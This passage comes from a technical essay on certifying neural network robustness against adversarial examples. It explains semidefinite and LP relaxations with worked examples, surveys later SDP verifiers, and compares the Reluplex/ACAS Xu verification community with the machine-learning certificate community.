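- z(z − x) = 0.

The third condition makes z equal to either 0 or x, and the other two rule out the smaller of them. The range of an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint, since x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. With these replacements, finding the worst-case margin becomes a quadratic program with the same maximum as the network, so no precision has been lost yet.

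Raghunathan and colleagues then give every product of two unknowns its own variable. For a single ReLU, these variables fill a 3 × 3 matrix P:

| | 1 | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | x | z |
| **x** | x | x² | xz |
| **z** | z | xz | z² |

Every constraint is linear in the entries of P. For example, z(z − x) = 0 means that the entry for z² equals the entry for xz. The entries must also be consistent, so the entry for x² must be the square of the entry for x. They are consistent exactly when P is positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first.

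The rank condition makes the problem hard, so Raghunathan and colleagues drop it and keep everything else. This leaves a semidefinite program that standard software can solve in polynomial time. Every input to the real network still corresponds to a permitted matrix, so the result is an upper bound.

### What the relaxation allows

As in the earlier method, the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are the dot products of some set of vectors. Each unknown x becomes a vector, and the constant 1 becomes a vector e of length 1. The relaxation gives x the value x·e, which is how far its vector extends along e. If all the vectors lie along e, they behave like ordinary numbers and the relaxation is exact, so any error comes from vectors that are partly perpendicular to e.

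For vectors, the condition z·(z − x) = 0 says that z is perpendicular to z − x. By Thales' theorem, z then lies on the sphere that has x as its diameter. The largest possible value of z is the height of the top of that sphere, measured along e:

(x·e + |x|)/2.

When x lies along e, the formula gives ReLU(x). For example, a value of 3 gives (3 + 3)/2 = 3, and a value of −3 gives (−3 + 3)/2 = 0. If x is instead a unit vector perpendicular to e, its value is 0 and so is its ReLU, but the formula gives 0.5.

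The range constraint limits how far sideways a vector can point. Write t for the value x·e and p for the length of the sideways part, so that |x|² = t² + p². The constraint then becomes

p² ≤ (u − t)(t − l).

The sideways part must be zero at both ends of the range and can be at most half the range's width in the middle, so narrower ranges give tighter bounds.

### The LP relaxation on the same small networks

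The LP relaxation keeps z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x but replaces the third condition with the straight line described for Wong and Kolter's method. If the input of a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, this line requires

z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For a unit taken alone, the LP relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite one. The semidefinite upper limit on z is a curve that shares the end points of the LP relaxation's line, (l, 0) and (u, u), and never falls below it. For an input range from −1 to 3 and an input of 0, the LP relaxation allows z up to 0.75 and the semidefinite one up to 0.87. The curve and the line coincide when the range is symmetric around 0.

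The semidefinite relaxation can give a tighter bound than the LP relaxation when several units share inputs, as in the two-input network from the first section. In that network, z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the largest value of z1 + z2 is 2. The LP relaxation requires z1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and z2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. These limits add up to x1 + 2, which is at most 3, so the LP bound is 3. The relaxation reaches this bound at the input (1, 0), where it allows each unit to output 1.5, although each actually outputs 1.

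For the semidefinite bound, let a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 be the vectors that enter the two units. The tops of the two spheres add up to

x1·e + (|a| + |b|)/2.

The first term is at most 1. For the second, the parallelogram law gives |a|² + |b|² = 2|x1|² + 2|x2|², which is at most 4. The sum |a| + |b| is largest when both lengths are √2, so the bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The relaxation reaches this bound when x1 equals e and x2 is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to e. The parallelogram law links the two units, since a longer a lowers the maximum length of b, but the LP relaxation does not link them.

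On this network the new bound equals the earlier one, which came from the steepest slope. The two bounds differ when the centre of the region moves to (3, 0), so that x1 lies between 2 and 4 and x2 still lies between −1 and 1. Both units then receive at least 1, so they are always active. The output is 2·x1, and its true maximum is 8.

The LP relaxation is exact for units that cannot switch, so it gives 8. In the semidefinite relaxation, x1 can be 4e while x2 is perpendicular to e with length 1. Each unit receives a vector with value 4 and length √17. Each output can reach (4 + √17)/2, so the bound is 4 + √17, about 8.12. The bound cannot be larger, because |a| + |b| is at most 2·√(|x1|² + |x2|²), with |x1| at most 4 and |x2| at most 1. The earlier bound adds the radius times the slope limit to the output at the centre, which gives 6 + 2.41 = 8.41.

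The semidefinite relaxation can also give the looser bound on a unit that does switch. For x between −1 and 1, the largest output of ReLU(x − 0.9) is 0.1. But if the vector x has length 1 and value 0.56, then x − 0.9e has length 0.9 and value −0.34, so the relaxation allows an output as high as the top of the sphere, (0.9 − 0.34)/2 = 0.28.

| Network and region | True maximum | LP relaxation | 2018 semidefinite relaxation | Earlier slope bound |
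|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, centre (0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Two units, centre (3, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8.12 | 8.41 |
| ReLU(x − 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 1 |

Neither relaxation is always tighter. The LP relaxation keeps the exact limit for each unit but loses the links between units, while the semidefinite relaxation keeps many of those links but lets sideways vectors exceed the limit for a single unit. Both bounds are valid, so one can take the smaller, or add the LP relaxation's straight line to the semidefinite program as a constraint. Later methods add the line, which would give bounds of 2.41, 8 and 0.1 on these three examples.

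### The gap on random networks

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the semidefinite bound can be tighter than the LP bound by a factor that grows with the size of the network. They proved this for a network with d inputs between −1 and 1 and one hidden layer of m units, whose output is the sum of those units. Each weight into the hidden layer is +1 or −1 at random. The LP bound is always at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with very high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

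The LP half of the proof needs only the input 0. Each unit's weighted sum could lie anywhere between −d and d, and the input 0 puts it in the middle of this range. At that point the LP relaxation allows all m units to output d/2 at once, although the real network outputs 0.

The semidefinite half uses the ReLU equation, which makes the squared length of each output vector equal to its dot product with the unit's input vector. Summing over all units shows that the combined length of the outputs (the square root of the sum of their squared lengths) is at most the combined length of the weighted sums, which is at most ‖W‖·√d, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the weights. The sum of m values is at most √m times their combined length, so the relaxation's bound is at most √m·√d·‖W‖. This is the spectral bound from the earlier comparison, which gave 2.83 on the two-input network. For inputs centred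 on 0, the new relaxation is therefore never looser than the spectral bound.

The spectral norm of a random m × d matrix of +1s and −1s is typically close to √m + √d, far below its largest possible value of √(md). With 500 inputs and 500 units, the LP bound is at least 125,000, while the semidefinite bound is at most about 22,000. This setting suits the semidefinite relaxation because every unit can switch and the weights have no pattern. The result shows how large the gap between the bounds can become, but it is weak evidence about trained networks, where many units may be unable to switch.

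### Several layers, and why the ranges matter

For a deeper network, the relaxation uses one matrix P with one row for the constant, one for each pixel and one for each hidden unit. Each layer adds its own ReLU constraints, which take the previous layer's outputs as inputs. For digit images and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, P has 1,135 rows.

Each constraint involves only two adjacent layers, which avoids the products of three unknowns that limited the earlier bound to networks with one hidden layer. The same construction works for convolutional networks, which can be written as large fully connected ones, and for attackers limited in the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel.

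The permitted perturbation determines the ranges l and u for the first layer. For later layers, Raghunathan and colleagues computed these ranges by interval arithmetic, which finds the smallest and largest possible value of each weighted sum, as Reluplex's bound tightening does.

Without ranges for the hidden units, the semidefinite program still gives a finite bound, but one so loose that it left more than 90% of images uncertified on real networks. The ReLU equation by itself only ensures that a unit's output vector is at most as long as its input vector, and a weighted sum of many vectors can be very long. The range constraint at each layer limits the sideways part of each vector again before it enters the next layer.

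### Three networks from other training methods

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three digit classifiers, none of which had been trained with it:

- their own network of 500 hidden units, trained against the earlier slope bound;
- a network of 500 hidden units from Wong and Kolter, trained against the LP bound;
- a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, trained only against PGD attacks, with no certificate in view.

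They evaluated every method on the same 1,000 random test images, with a perturbation radius of 0.1. The table gives the PGD error and the certified error under each bound.

| Trained against | PGD error | 2018 semidefinite relaxation | LP relaxation | Earlier slope bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the slope bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| the LP bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | does not apply |

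The new relaxation had the lowest certified error on all three networks, and on each of the first two it beat the bound that the network was trained to reduce. The third result matters most for verifying networks that were not trained to be certified. That network was adversarially trained and looked robust, but the LP relaxation could not certify a single image. The semidefinite relaxation proved that the network's error under any permitted attack is at most 18%. It also beat a time-limited exact solver, which left about 30% of the images uncertified on the first network.

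Some of these figures differ from those in the group's ICLR paper. In that paper, the LP bound left 99% of images uncertified on the first network. On Wong and Kolter's network, the PGD error was 22% and the LP bound's certified error was 26%, compared with 18% and 22% here. Raghunathan and colleagues do not explain the changes, so figures can be safely compared only within one table.

For images that the PGD attack failed to break, Raghunathan and colleagues measured how far the correct class still led after the attack. The average lead was 4.5 on images the relaxation certified and 1.2 on those it did not. The researchers suggested that stronger attacks might succeed on many of the uncertified images. But the same pattern would appear if those images were safe and the bound slightly too high, since a small excess is enough to lose the certificate when the lead is small.

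Solving the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the LP. At that speed, 1,000 images would take over 17 days per network on one machine. Standard solvers could not handle convolutional networks, which were already more accurate and more robust on digits.

### When the relaxation is exact

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, asked when dropping the rank condition does not loosen the bound. He studied a restricted attack, in which the attacker looks for the smallest input change that brings the network's hidden outputs within a distance ρ of a chosen target. An ordinary attacker accepts any output that gives the wrong class.

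Zhang found the condition under which the relaxation is exact for a single ReLU. If the input is −1 and the target output is 1, the relaxation is exact when ρ is below 0.5 or at least 1, and loose in between. With ρ = 0.6, the output must reach 0.4, so the input must move from −1 to 0.4, a distance of 1.4. The relaxation also allows a vector that points partly sideways, at a distance of about 1.386. It slightly understates the change an attacker needs, so it remains sound.

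Zhang proved that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer if ρ is small enough compared with the target outputs and the weights satisfy a condition that requires no more hidden units than inputs. This is consistent with the gap between 2 and 2.41 in the two-input example, which also has one hidden layer. The ordinary attack corresponds to letting ρ grow without limit while the target moves away, and the relaxation is generally loose in that case.

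For several layers, the relaxation is usually loose even in the restricted problem. Zhang's smallest example is ReLU(ReLU(x)), which equals ReLU(x), so the second layer doesn't change the function the network computes. In the relaxation, however, the target now confines the first unit's output vector to a hyperboloid instead of a ball around the target. The hyperboloid curves away from e so gently that a vector can tilt sideways without getting much longer, and the tilted vectors may give a lower value than the true solution.

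Zhang checked this on 1,000 cases per setting. With a convolutional digit classifier, the relaxation was exact in every case for the first layer alone and in none for two or more layers. But a certificate requires only that the upper bound on the margin be negative, so a loose relaxation can still certify most images, as it did on the network trained against PGD.

### The same bound with far less memory

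Standard solvers for semidefinite programs need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of units, or about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 units. In 2020, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, including all three Stanford authors, solved the same relaxation with memory proportional to the number of units (*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*).

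They used duality, as the 2018 training method had. The two-input network shows the idea. For every permitted input, the real values satisfy z1(x1 + x2) − z1² = 0 and z2(x1 − x2) − z2² = 0, while 1 − x1² and 1 − x2² are never negative. The output z1 + z2 is therefore at most

z1 + z2 + [z1(x1 + x2) − z1²] + [z2(x1 − x2) − z2²] + (1 − x1²) + ½(1 − x2²).

If we drop the constraints and let x1, x2, z1 and z2 be any numbers, the expression is largest when z1 = (1 + x1 + x2)/2 and z2 = (1 + x1 − x2)/2. Substituting these values leaves 2 + x1 − ½x1², which is never more than 2.5, so the network's output can't exceed 2.5 either. The weights on the four added terms (1, 1, 1 and ½) were a guess, and any such guess gives a valid bound if the resulting maximum is finite. The weights 0.71, 0.71, 0.85 and 0.35 lower the bound to 2.41, the tightest this relaxation can give.

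For a large network, a poor guess can make the maximum infinite. Dathathri and colleagues avoided this by adding constraints that keep every unit within its range. The bound then rises by an amount that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, and it is valid for any non-negative weights. The solver can stop as soon as the bound is low enough to certify the image.

The solver never stores the matrix. It finds the eigenvalue iteratively by multiplying the matrix by vectors, and each product takes about as much work as running the network forwards and backwards once, which graphics cards do quickly. For the reported bound, Dathathri and colleagues recomputed the eigenvalue with a full decomposition, because an inexact estimate could give a false certificate. On a large convolutional network, this took 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for the estimate.

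They tested each network, including the three from 2018, on 500 images. The last two rows are for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at a radius of 2/255. The other rows are for digits at a radius of 0.1.

| Network | PGD error | Certified error, semidefinite | Certified error, LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained against the slope bound | 13.6% | 14.8% | 60.5% |
| Digits, trained against the LP bound | 18.8% | 19.8% | 20.6% |
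| Digits, four layers, trained against PGD | 6.6% | 9.0% | 73.4% |
| Digits, convolutional, trained against PGD | 4.8% | 12.2% | 99.6% |
| Photographs, smaller convolutional | 47.0% | 60.4% | 94.2% |
| Photographs, larger convolutional | 36.0% | 67.2% | 97.8% |

On the convolutional digit classifier, the share of images proved safe rose from 0.4% with the LP relaxation to 87.8% with the semidefinite one. No earlier method had proved nearly as large a share safe on a network of this size trained without regard to verification.

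The semidefinite and LP figures in the first and third rows are much better than in 2018, while those in the second row have hardly changed. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the improvement to tighter ranges for the hidden units, which they computed with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. The solver is not the cause, because its bounds were slightly worse than those of the standard software on matching cases. Their explanation is plausible for the four-layer network. But the first network has only one hidden layer, so interval arithmetic already gives the exact ranges, and tighter ranges cannot explain why the LP relaxation's certified error fell from 97% to 60.5%. Something else in the set-up must differ, perhaps whether altered pixels may leave the interval from 0 to 1.

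Even so, the third row bears on the open question from 2018. In the 2020 test, the gap between PGD error and certified error on the same network shrank to 2.4 percentage points. This suggests that most of the images in the old gap were safe and the earlier bound was too loose.

The larger networks were harder to certify. One image could take up to three hours on a graphics card, and on the larger photograph classifier the certified error was 31 percentage points above the PGD error. Dathathri and colleagues reported that this gap kept widening as networks grew in preliminary experiments, and concluded that scaling further would need a better formulation or better optimisation.

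They also verified a property unrelated to classification, using the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which turns a short code into an image of a digit. The property was that every code within a given radius of an image's own code produces a picture close to that image, measured by the sum of squared pixel differences. This measure is quadratic, so the semidefinite relaxation can express it directly, whereas an LP needs a further approximation. The semidefinite method verified half the images at a radius of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for propagating simple intervals through the decoder.

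### Faster and tighter versions

Later methods try either to reduce the computation or to close more of the gap. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds one idea from the semidefinite relaxation to CROWN, which is much faster. It covers attacks that change the image by up to a fixed straight-line distance, so the permitted images form a ball. CROWN-style methods enclose this ball in a box before bounding the ReLUs, and in n dimensions the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

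ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) equals (x1 + x2)/2 + (|x1| + |x2|)/2. If the point (x1, x2) is at most 1 from the origin, the first part is at most √2/2, about 0.71. Bounding the second part over the box |x1|, |x2| ≤ 1 gives 1, for a total of 1.71. Bounding it over the disc gives √2/2 again, which lowers the total to the true maximum of √2, about 1.41. Chiu and colleagues derived bounds of this tighter kind for whole layers from a semidefinite program that they solved by hand. Each layer adds only one adjustable number, whereas a full semidefinite method needs one for every pair of units.

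Their largest network, a classifier for photographs, had 2.47 million weights and about 65,000 units. The method certified 63.5% of 200 images in an average of 73 seconds each, while PGD showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%. The same CROWN-based verifier without the new limits certified 2.5%, and multiplying the spectral norms of the layers certified 47.5%.

On a small digit classifier, though, a full semidefinite solver certified 53% and SDP-CROWN only 32.5%. Three slower CROWN-based verifiers also did better than SDP-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have gentle slopes, so these results don't show how the method would do on networks trained without verification in mind. The results also don't apply to the per-pixel attacker of the 2018 experiments.

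The 2018 relaxation needs a separate program for each wrong class, or nine per digit image and 99 per image for a data set with 100 classes. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) adds variables that select the most dangerous wrong class, so that a single program covers every wrong class. It also splits the large matrix into smaller ones for neighbouring layers and removes units that cannot switch. Without splitting the matrix, the 2018 relaxation took an average of nearly two hours per image on one of the paper's digit classifiers and about 13.5 hours on a larger one.

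| Network | Single program: images certified | Time per image | One program per class: images certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller digit classifier | 25 of 96 | 5,896 s | 41 of 96 | 3,699 s |
| Larger digit classifier | 71 of 100 | 5,054 s | 56 of 100 | 12,184 s |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 121 of 139 | 2,091 s | not completed | 92,776 s (one image) |

The single program was slower and weaker on the smaller digit classifier. Removing units that are always active replaces some exact equations with inequalities, which does more harm than good on a small network. A simpler version with one program per class and without some of the extra constraints took 559 and 906 seconds on the two digit classifiers and certified as many images as the slower version. The single program is therefore useful mainly when there are many classes.

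Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tightened the bound itself in *(DNN)²* by adding constraints that the 2018 relaxation leaves out. For each ReLU, the output z and the difference z − x are both at least 0, so the product of any two such numbers, even from different units, must also be at least 0. At the 2018 relaxation's solution for the two-input network, the vectors z1 − (x1 + x2) and z2 − (x1 − x2) have a dot product of about −0.21, which no real input could produce. Apart from rotations, that is the only solution that reaches 1 + √2 (about 2.41), so adding the missing constraints must lower the bound.

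They report that, across 100 ReLU networks, the tightened relaxation gave the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the 2018 one left large gaps. To solve the tightened version quickly, they replaced the large matrix with two numbers per unknown. Their computing time then grew linearly with network size, while the standard solver's grew cubically.

This shortcut makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. Its result isn't a valid bound until a further check confirms that the solution is globally optimal. The usual check fails here because the constraints allow many sets of dual weights, and even at the true optimum the solver may return a set that doesn't prove optimality. Zhang and colleagues therefore search among these sets for one that does. When the search fails, the method can't certify that image, even if the value it computed is accurate.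 Their comparison also required networks small enough for an exact solver to find the right answers, so it doesn't show how tight the relaxation stays on networks as large as Dathathri and colleagues' convolutional classifiers.

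## Where the two groups published, what they tested and what they called success

Researchers who work on certificates compare bounds mainly by the share of test images each proves safe, while Katz's group compared solvers by how many queries each settled within a time limit. These measures come from two research communities with their own conferences, funders and test problems, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

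### Conferences, code and funding

Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex in Heidelberg in July 2017 at the 29th CAV, a conference mainly about proving properties of hardware and software. Authors can submit their code and data, called the "artifact", for volunteers to rerun, and the published Reluplex paper carries the stamp for an evaluated artifact. Under the following year's rules, evaluators scored each artifact from 1 to 5 on several criteria, such as the share of the paper's figures and tables that it reproduced. To count as repeatable, an artifact needed an average of at least 3, the score for meeting expectations, and no score of 1.

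The machine learning group presented its first method as a poster at ICLR 2018 and its second at NeurIPS. Raghunathan and colleagues put the code, data and experiments for both papers on CodaLab, a site that stores experiments so that others can rerun them. Neither conference scored code in 2018, so checking it was left to interested readers.

The trained networks were at least as useful to others as the code. Researchers were still testing Marabou's proofs on the ACAS Xu networks in 2022, and Dathathri's group certified the 2018 digit classifiers again in 2020. But rerunning code doesn't catch errors in a paper's text. Reviewers at CAV let through a printed split rule too weak to prove most properties, and reviewers at ICLR let through a matrix with some entries in the wrong place.

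Katz and colleagues had a grant from Intel for the Reluplex work. They thanked Neal Suchy of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies aircraft in the United States, and Lindsey Kuper of Intel, later first author on the 2018 paper on scaling up verification. Raghunathan and colleagues had awards from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which both fund research on risks from advanced AI. Steinhardt also held two graduate fellowships.

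The funding only partly explains the choice of problems. Choosing an aircraft system fits well with having a contact at the aviation regulator, but neither of the machine learning papers discusses advanced AI. Both papers start from the arms race between attacks and defences and test their methods on handwritten digits.

### Five inputs against 784

Engineers had specified what the ACAS Xu networks should do before anyone trained them. Large commercial aircraft must carry an older system called TCAS, which warns pilots of possible collisions. To design its successor, engineers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions made with uncertain information, and computed the advice that best balances the risk of collision against needless alerts. The lookup table holds this advice for every situation.

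Katz and colleagues also print a map of a head-on encounter in which the colour of each point shows the best advice if the intruder were there. The map suggests three kinds of property to verify: the network should not order unnecessary turns, an area of uniform advice should not contain stray alerts, and strong turns should not appear when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. All ten properties are of these kinds.

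However, Katz and colleagues report that a network can sometimes outperform the table, because its scores vary continuously while the table's entries are discrete. When the two disagree, an engineer has to decide which is right. For the counterexample to property 8, the developers judged the table to be right and planned to retrain the network.

Nobody has such a table for handwritten digits. An MNIST image is a list of 784 brightness values, and there is no formula for which lists show a seven. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore used the only specification available from the data, which is that small changes to a labelled test image should not change the classifier's answer. This requires only labelled images and a radius, so it applies to any classifier.

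Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of every input gives 32 parts for a network with five inputs and about 10^236 parts for one with 784.

A proved ACAS Xu property holds throughout a region of flight situations that somebody chose because it matters, whereas a certificate for an image covers only a tiny neighbourhood around that image. At a radius of 0.1, each pixel can vary over at most 0.2 of its range, so the neighbourhood fills at most 0.2^784, or about 10^−548, of the space of possible images. The neighbourhoods of ten thousand test images together fill at most about 10^−544.

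Certified error on the test set therefore gives a statistical estimate of the rate on other images. If the test images are a random sample of the images the classifier will be used on, a certified error of 35% on 10,000 images implies a rate between about 34% and 36% on new ones, with 95% confidence. For the later figure of 18% on 1,000 images, the range is about 16% to 20%. The ACAS Xu proofs need no assumption about which situations are likely, but they cover only the listed regions.

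A certificate can also be useful for a new image while the classifier is in operation. Suppose an attacker has changed an image by at most ε per pixel, and the classifier's answer on the changed image has a certificate at radius ε. The original image is within ε of the changed one, so the attack did not change the classifier's answer. That answer may still be wrong, and a new image has no label to check it against.

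### What each group counted

| | Reluplex group | Semidefinite certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | queries settled within a time limit | certified error over a test set |
| Failures found in the network | counterexamples | PGD error |
| Undecided cases | timeouts, listed separately | counted in the certified error; their share is the gap between certified error and PGD error |
| Size handled | 300 ReLUs and 5 inputs | 350 to 500 ReLUs and 784 inputs |
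| Quality of the network itself | the listed properties | clean error (error on unaltered images) |

The groups treat undecided cases differently. Katz and colleagues listed the four timeouts on property 1 separately and drew no conclusion about those networks. Certified error includes every undecided image as an error, so the machine learning papers also report PGD error.

Certified error includes clean error, which counts the images that a network misclassifies without any attack, so a classifier can't do well just by always giving the same answer. One that labels every image "seven" would have a certified error of about 90%, even though no attack could change its output.

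The list of ACAS Xu properties offers less protection of this sort. A network that ignores its inputs and always advises a weak left turn, with "clear of conflict" scored second best, would satisfy six of the ten properties. It never gives the all-clear when an intruder is ahead and never advises a strong turn. Only properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 rule it out, because they require other advice, and Katz and colleagues checked each of these on a single network. So for at least 41 of the 45 networks, the verified properties alone don't rule out this behavior. The developers had other evidence against it from simulations and from comparing the networks with the table, which the proofs add to but can't replace.

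### The same experiment by both measures

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defences, worked with Katz, Barrett and Dill on *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*. They used Reluplex on a small digit classifier with 72 hidden units to find the nearest adversarial example to each of ten images. Raghunathan and colleagues wanted a comparison for their own network, and Carlini's group sent them the error rates. They thank Katz for these in their ICLR paper.

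The experiment succeeded by the standard used for solvers, because the search found each distance exactly, whereas an attack or a certificate would only have bounded it. Exact distances can also be used to measure how close an attack comes to the best possible one.

By the machine learning group's standards, the network was poor. It misclassified four of the ten images before any attack, and Raghunathan and colleagues report that it failed on six of ten at a radius of 0.05. An attacker could also push three of the four already misclassified images to a different wrong answer with a change of less than 0.07. Raghunathan and colleagues' own network had a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error of 35% at a radius of 0.1. Ten images are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if they had been a random sample, six failures in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to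 88%.

The machine learning group's result looks much weaker when judged as a set of queries than it did at ICLR. PGD broke about 15% of the 10,000 test images and the certificate covered 65%. The remaining 2,000 or so images had neither a counterexample nor a proof, and a reviewer at CAV would not be impressed by a solver that timed out on that many queries.

The verdicts differ because the measures evaluate different things. The count of settled queries measures a solver's performance on given networks. Certified error depends on both the network and the bound, and a change in either can change it greatly. When Tjeng and Tedrake ran an exact solver on the network trained against the slope bound, the certified error was about 30%. On two convolutional classifiers it was 4.4% and 7.2%, and Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the improvement to the convolutional design. Comparing two bounds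 by certified error is therefore fair only if both are applied to the same network and the same images.

### What each specification leaves out

Raghunathan and colleagues wrote in the ICLR paper that a limit on the change to each pixel is a common stand-in for "imperceptible", which is hard to define formally. They did not claim that the limit captures what an attacker can do. They studied it because nobody knew how to build an accurate and robust image classifier even for this simplified attacker.

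Their NeurIPS paper goes further and describes guarantees against bounded changes as "sufficient but not necessary" for robustness against real adversaries. But the successful attacks it then lists, which make visible but inconspicuous changes or reword a text without changing its meaning, support a different conclusion. If someone sticks a small printed patch on an object, some pixels may change from 0 to 1, ten times the usual radius of 0.1. A classifier certified at that radius could still be fooled, so the guarantee is not sufficient against this attacker. It may not be necessary either, since someone who can only add patches cannot adjust every pixel by 0.1. The guarantee is sufficient against attackers who stay within the radius, and certified error is a limit on the damage that those attackers can do.

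When Katz and colleagues verified robustness on an ACAS Xu network, they expected the safe radius to vary between inputs, and concluded that engineers would have to set an acceptable radius for each point individually. For example, an aircraft just inside the area for "weak left" should receive different advice after a small change in position, so a counterexample there is not a fault in the network. Certified error uses one radius for every test image, which is reasonable only if a change within that radius would alter the correct digit for hardly any images.

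The machine learning group considered properties like those of ACAS Xu worth certifying. In the ICLR paper, they cited Reluplex when they listed the safety of air traffic control systems as an area where certificates would be desirable, along with self-driving cars and critical infrastructure such as internet traffic routing. Unlike air traffic control, ACAS Xu runs on board the aircraft and advises it directly. Raghunathan and colleagues also wrote that ending the problem of adversarial images would take strong enough specifications of robustness, along with better bounds and networks.

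Few systems have properties like these. The ACAS Xu list exists because engineers already had the table, and even then property 2 was a mistake. A network that recognises objects in photographs usually does not replace an earlier system that could serve as a standard, so its developers would have to write the list from scratch.

Each method can also handle the kind of property the other group tested. Reluplex has checked robustness on an ACAS Xu network, and the semidefinite relaxation could check property 3, which says that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The property is violated only if all four other scores are at least as high as the score for "clear of conflict". To rule this out, one can add a variable t that is no larger than any of the four differences between another score and the score for "clear of conflict", then compute an upper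 bound on t over the input region. If the bound is negative, the property holds. This adds only four linear constraints to the semidefinite program.

The bound might still be too loose to prove anything, because the relaxation gets looser as the units' input ranges widen, and some ACAS Xu regions are very wide. Property 3 would be a better candidate than property 1 because its region is narrow.

### Where the authors went next

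CAV gave its 2024 award to all five Reluplex authors for bringing computer-aided verification to real neural networks. The awards in the previous two years went to techniques for checking ordinary programs, so the verification community was treating Reluplex as part of its own tradition. By 2026 the paper had 1,327 citations in the Scopus database.

Members of the group had meanwhile moved towards the other community. Kochenderfer co-wrote a software package for sound verification, which Liu, Arnon and colleagues describe in *NeuralVerification.jl*. Its methods draw on reachability analysis (computing the set of all outputs a network can produce), optimisation and search. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, which Kochenderfer and Barrett wrote with several of the same colleagues, covers both Reluplex and the machine learning group's first certificate.

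Barrett's group later published at machine learning conferences, including the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, where *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* appeared in 2023. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities and occurs throughout the networks behind language models. It is smooth, so it has no active and inactive states to split on. The paper bounds softmax from above and below with functions that an optimiser can handle, an approach much closer to the certificate work than to Reluplex.

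*VeriX* (2023) appeared at NeurIPS but kept the exact approach. It explains a classifier's answer by finding a set of pixels that guarantees the answer even if all the other pixels change within the permitted radius. The method goes through the pixels one at a time, using a solver such as Marabou to check whether the answer can change when the current pixel and those already freed all vary. If the solver returns UNSAT, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, it joins the explanation.

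In the two-input network, for example, suppose the answer is "yes" when the output is at least 1, the input is (1, 0) and the radius is 1. With x1 fixed at 1, the output is 2 for every permitted x2, so x2 stays free. If x1 can vary as well, the input (0, 0) gives an output of 0 and changes the answer. The explanation is therefore x1 alone. Each step is an ordinary verification query, so the group changed its question and audience but kept the method it brought from formal verification.

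Raghunathan and Liang moved from pixel limits to text in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), written with Robin Jia and Kerem Göksel. It addresses the attacks on language that the NeurIPS paper had mentioned. The attacker may replace any word of a text with a similar word from a fixed list. If each word of a 100-word film review has five alternatives, there are 6^100 versions, or about 10^78. Networks represent words as lists of numbers, so the method encloses each word and its alternatives in a box, passes the boxes through the network by interval arithmetic, and trains the network to keep the resulting bound on its error small. On film reviews, the trained classifiers were 75% accurate when an attack chose the substitutions, compared with 8% for classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

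The change went beyond using a new data set. Someone had to decide which words count as similar, so the specification contained a human judgement about the subject, as the ACAS Xu properties do. The group also used neither of its semidefinite bounds and relied instead on the simple range calculation that had been only a preliminary step in the 2018 relaxation.

By 2021, the machine learning and verification communities had started to share events. That year's VNN-COMP, a contest between neural network verifiers, took place alongside the verification conference CAV. The highest-scoring team included Zico Kolter, whose LP bound had been the main rival to the first semidefinite certificate.

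Most of the authors have stayed in universities. Katz was at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem by July 2018, and Marabou grew out of his group's continued work with Barrett's at Stanford. The 2024 award lists Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer at Stanford and Julian at Wing, a drone delivery company. Liang also stayed at Stanford. Steinhardt joined the faculty at the University of California, Berkeley, and in 2024 co-founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. Raghunathan took a post at Carnegie Mellon, where Kolter works.

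## Exact answers against bounds that can be computed

The two groups accepted different risks, since Reluplex's exact search may never finish and a semidefinite bound may be too loose to prove anything. In their ICLR paper, Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged that an SMT solver is correct whenever it finishes, and objected mainly that it is slow.

The two-input network, whose largest output is 2, shows what each side gives up.

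| Claim about the output | Case-splitting search | Semidefinite relaxation (bound 2.41) | LP relaxation (bound 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| never exceeds 1.5 | false, with a counterexample | no verdict | no verdict |
| never exceeds 2.2 | proved | no verdict | no verdict |
| never exceeds 2.5 | proved | proved | no verdict |
| never exceeds 3.2 | proved | proved | proved |

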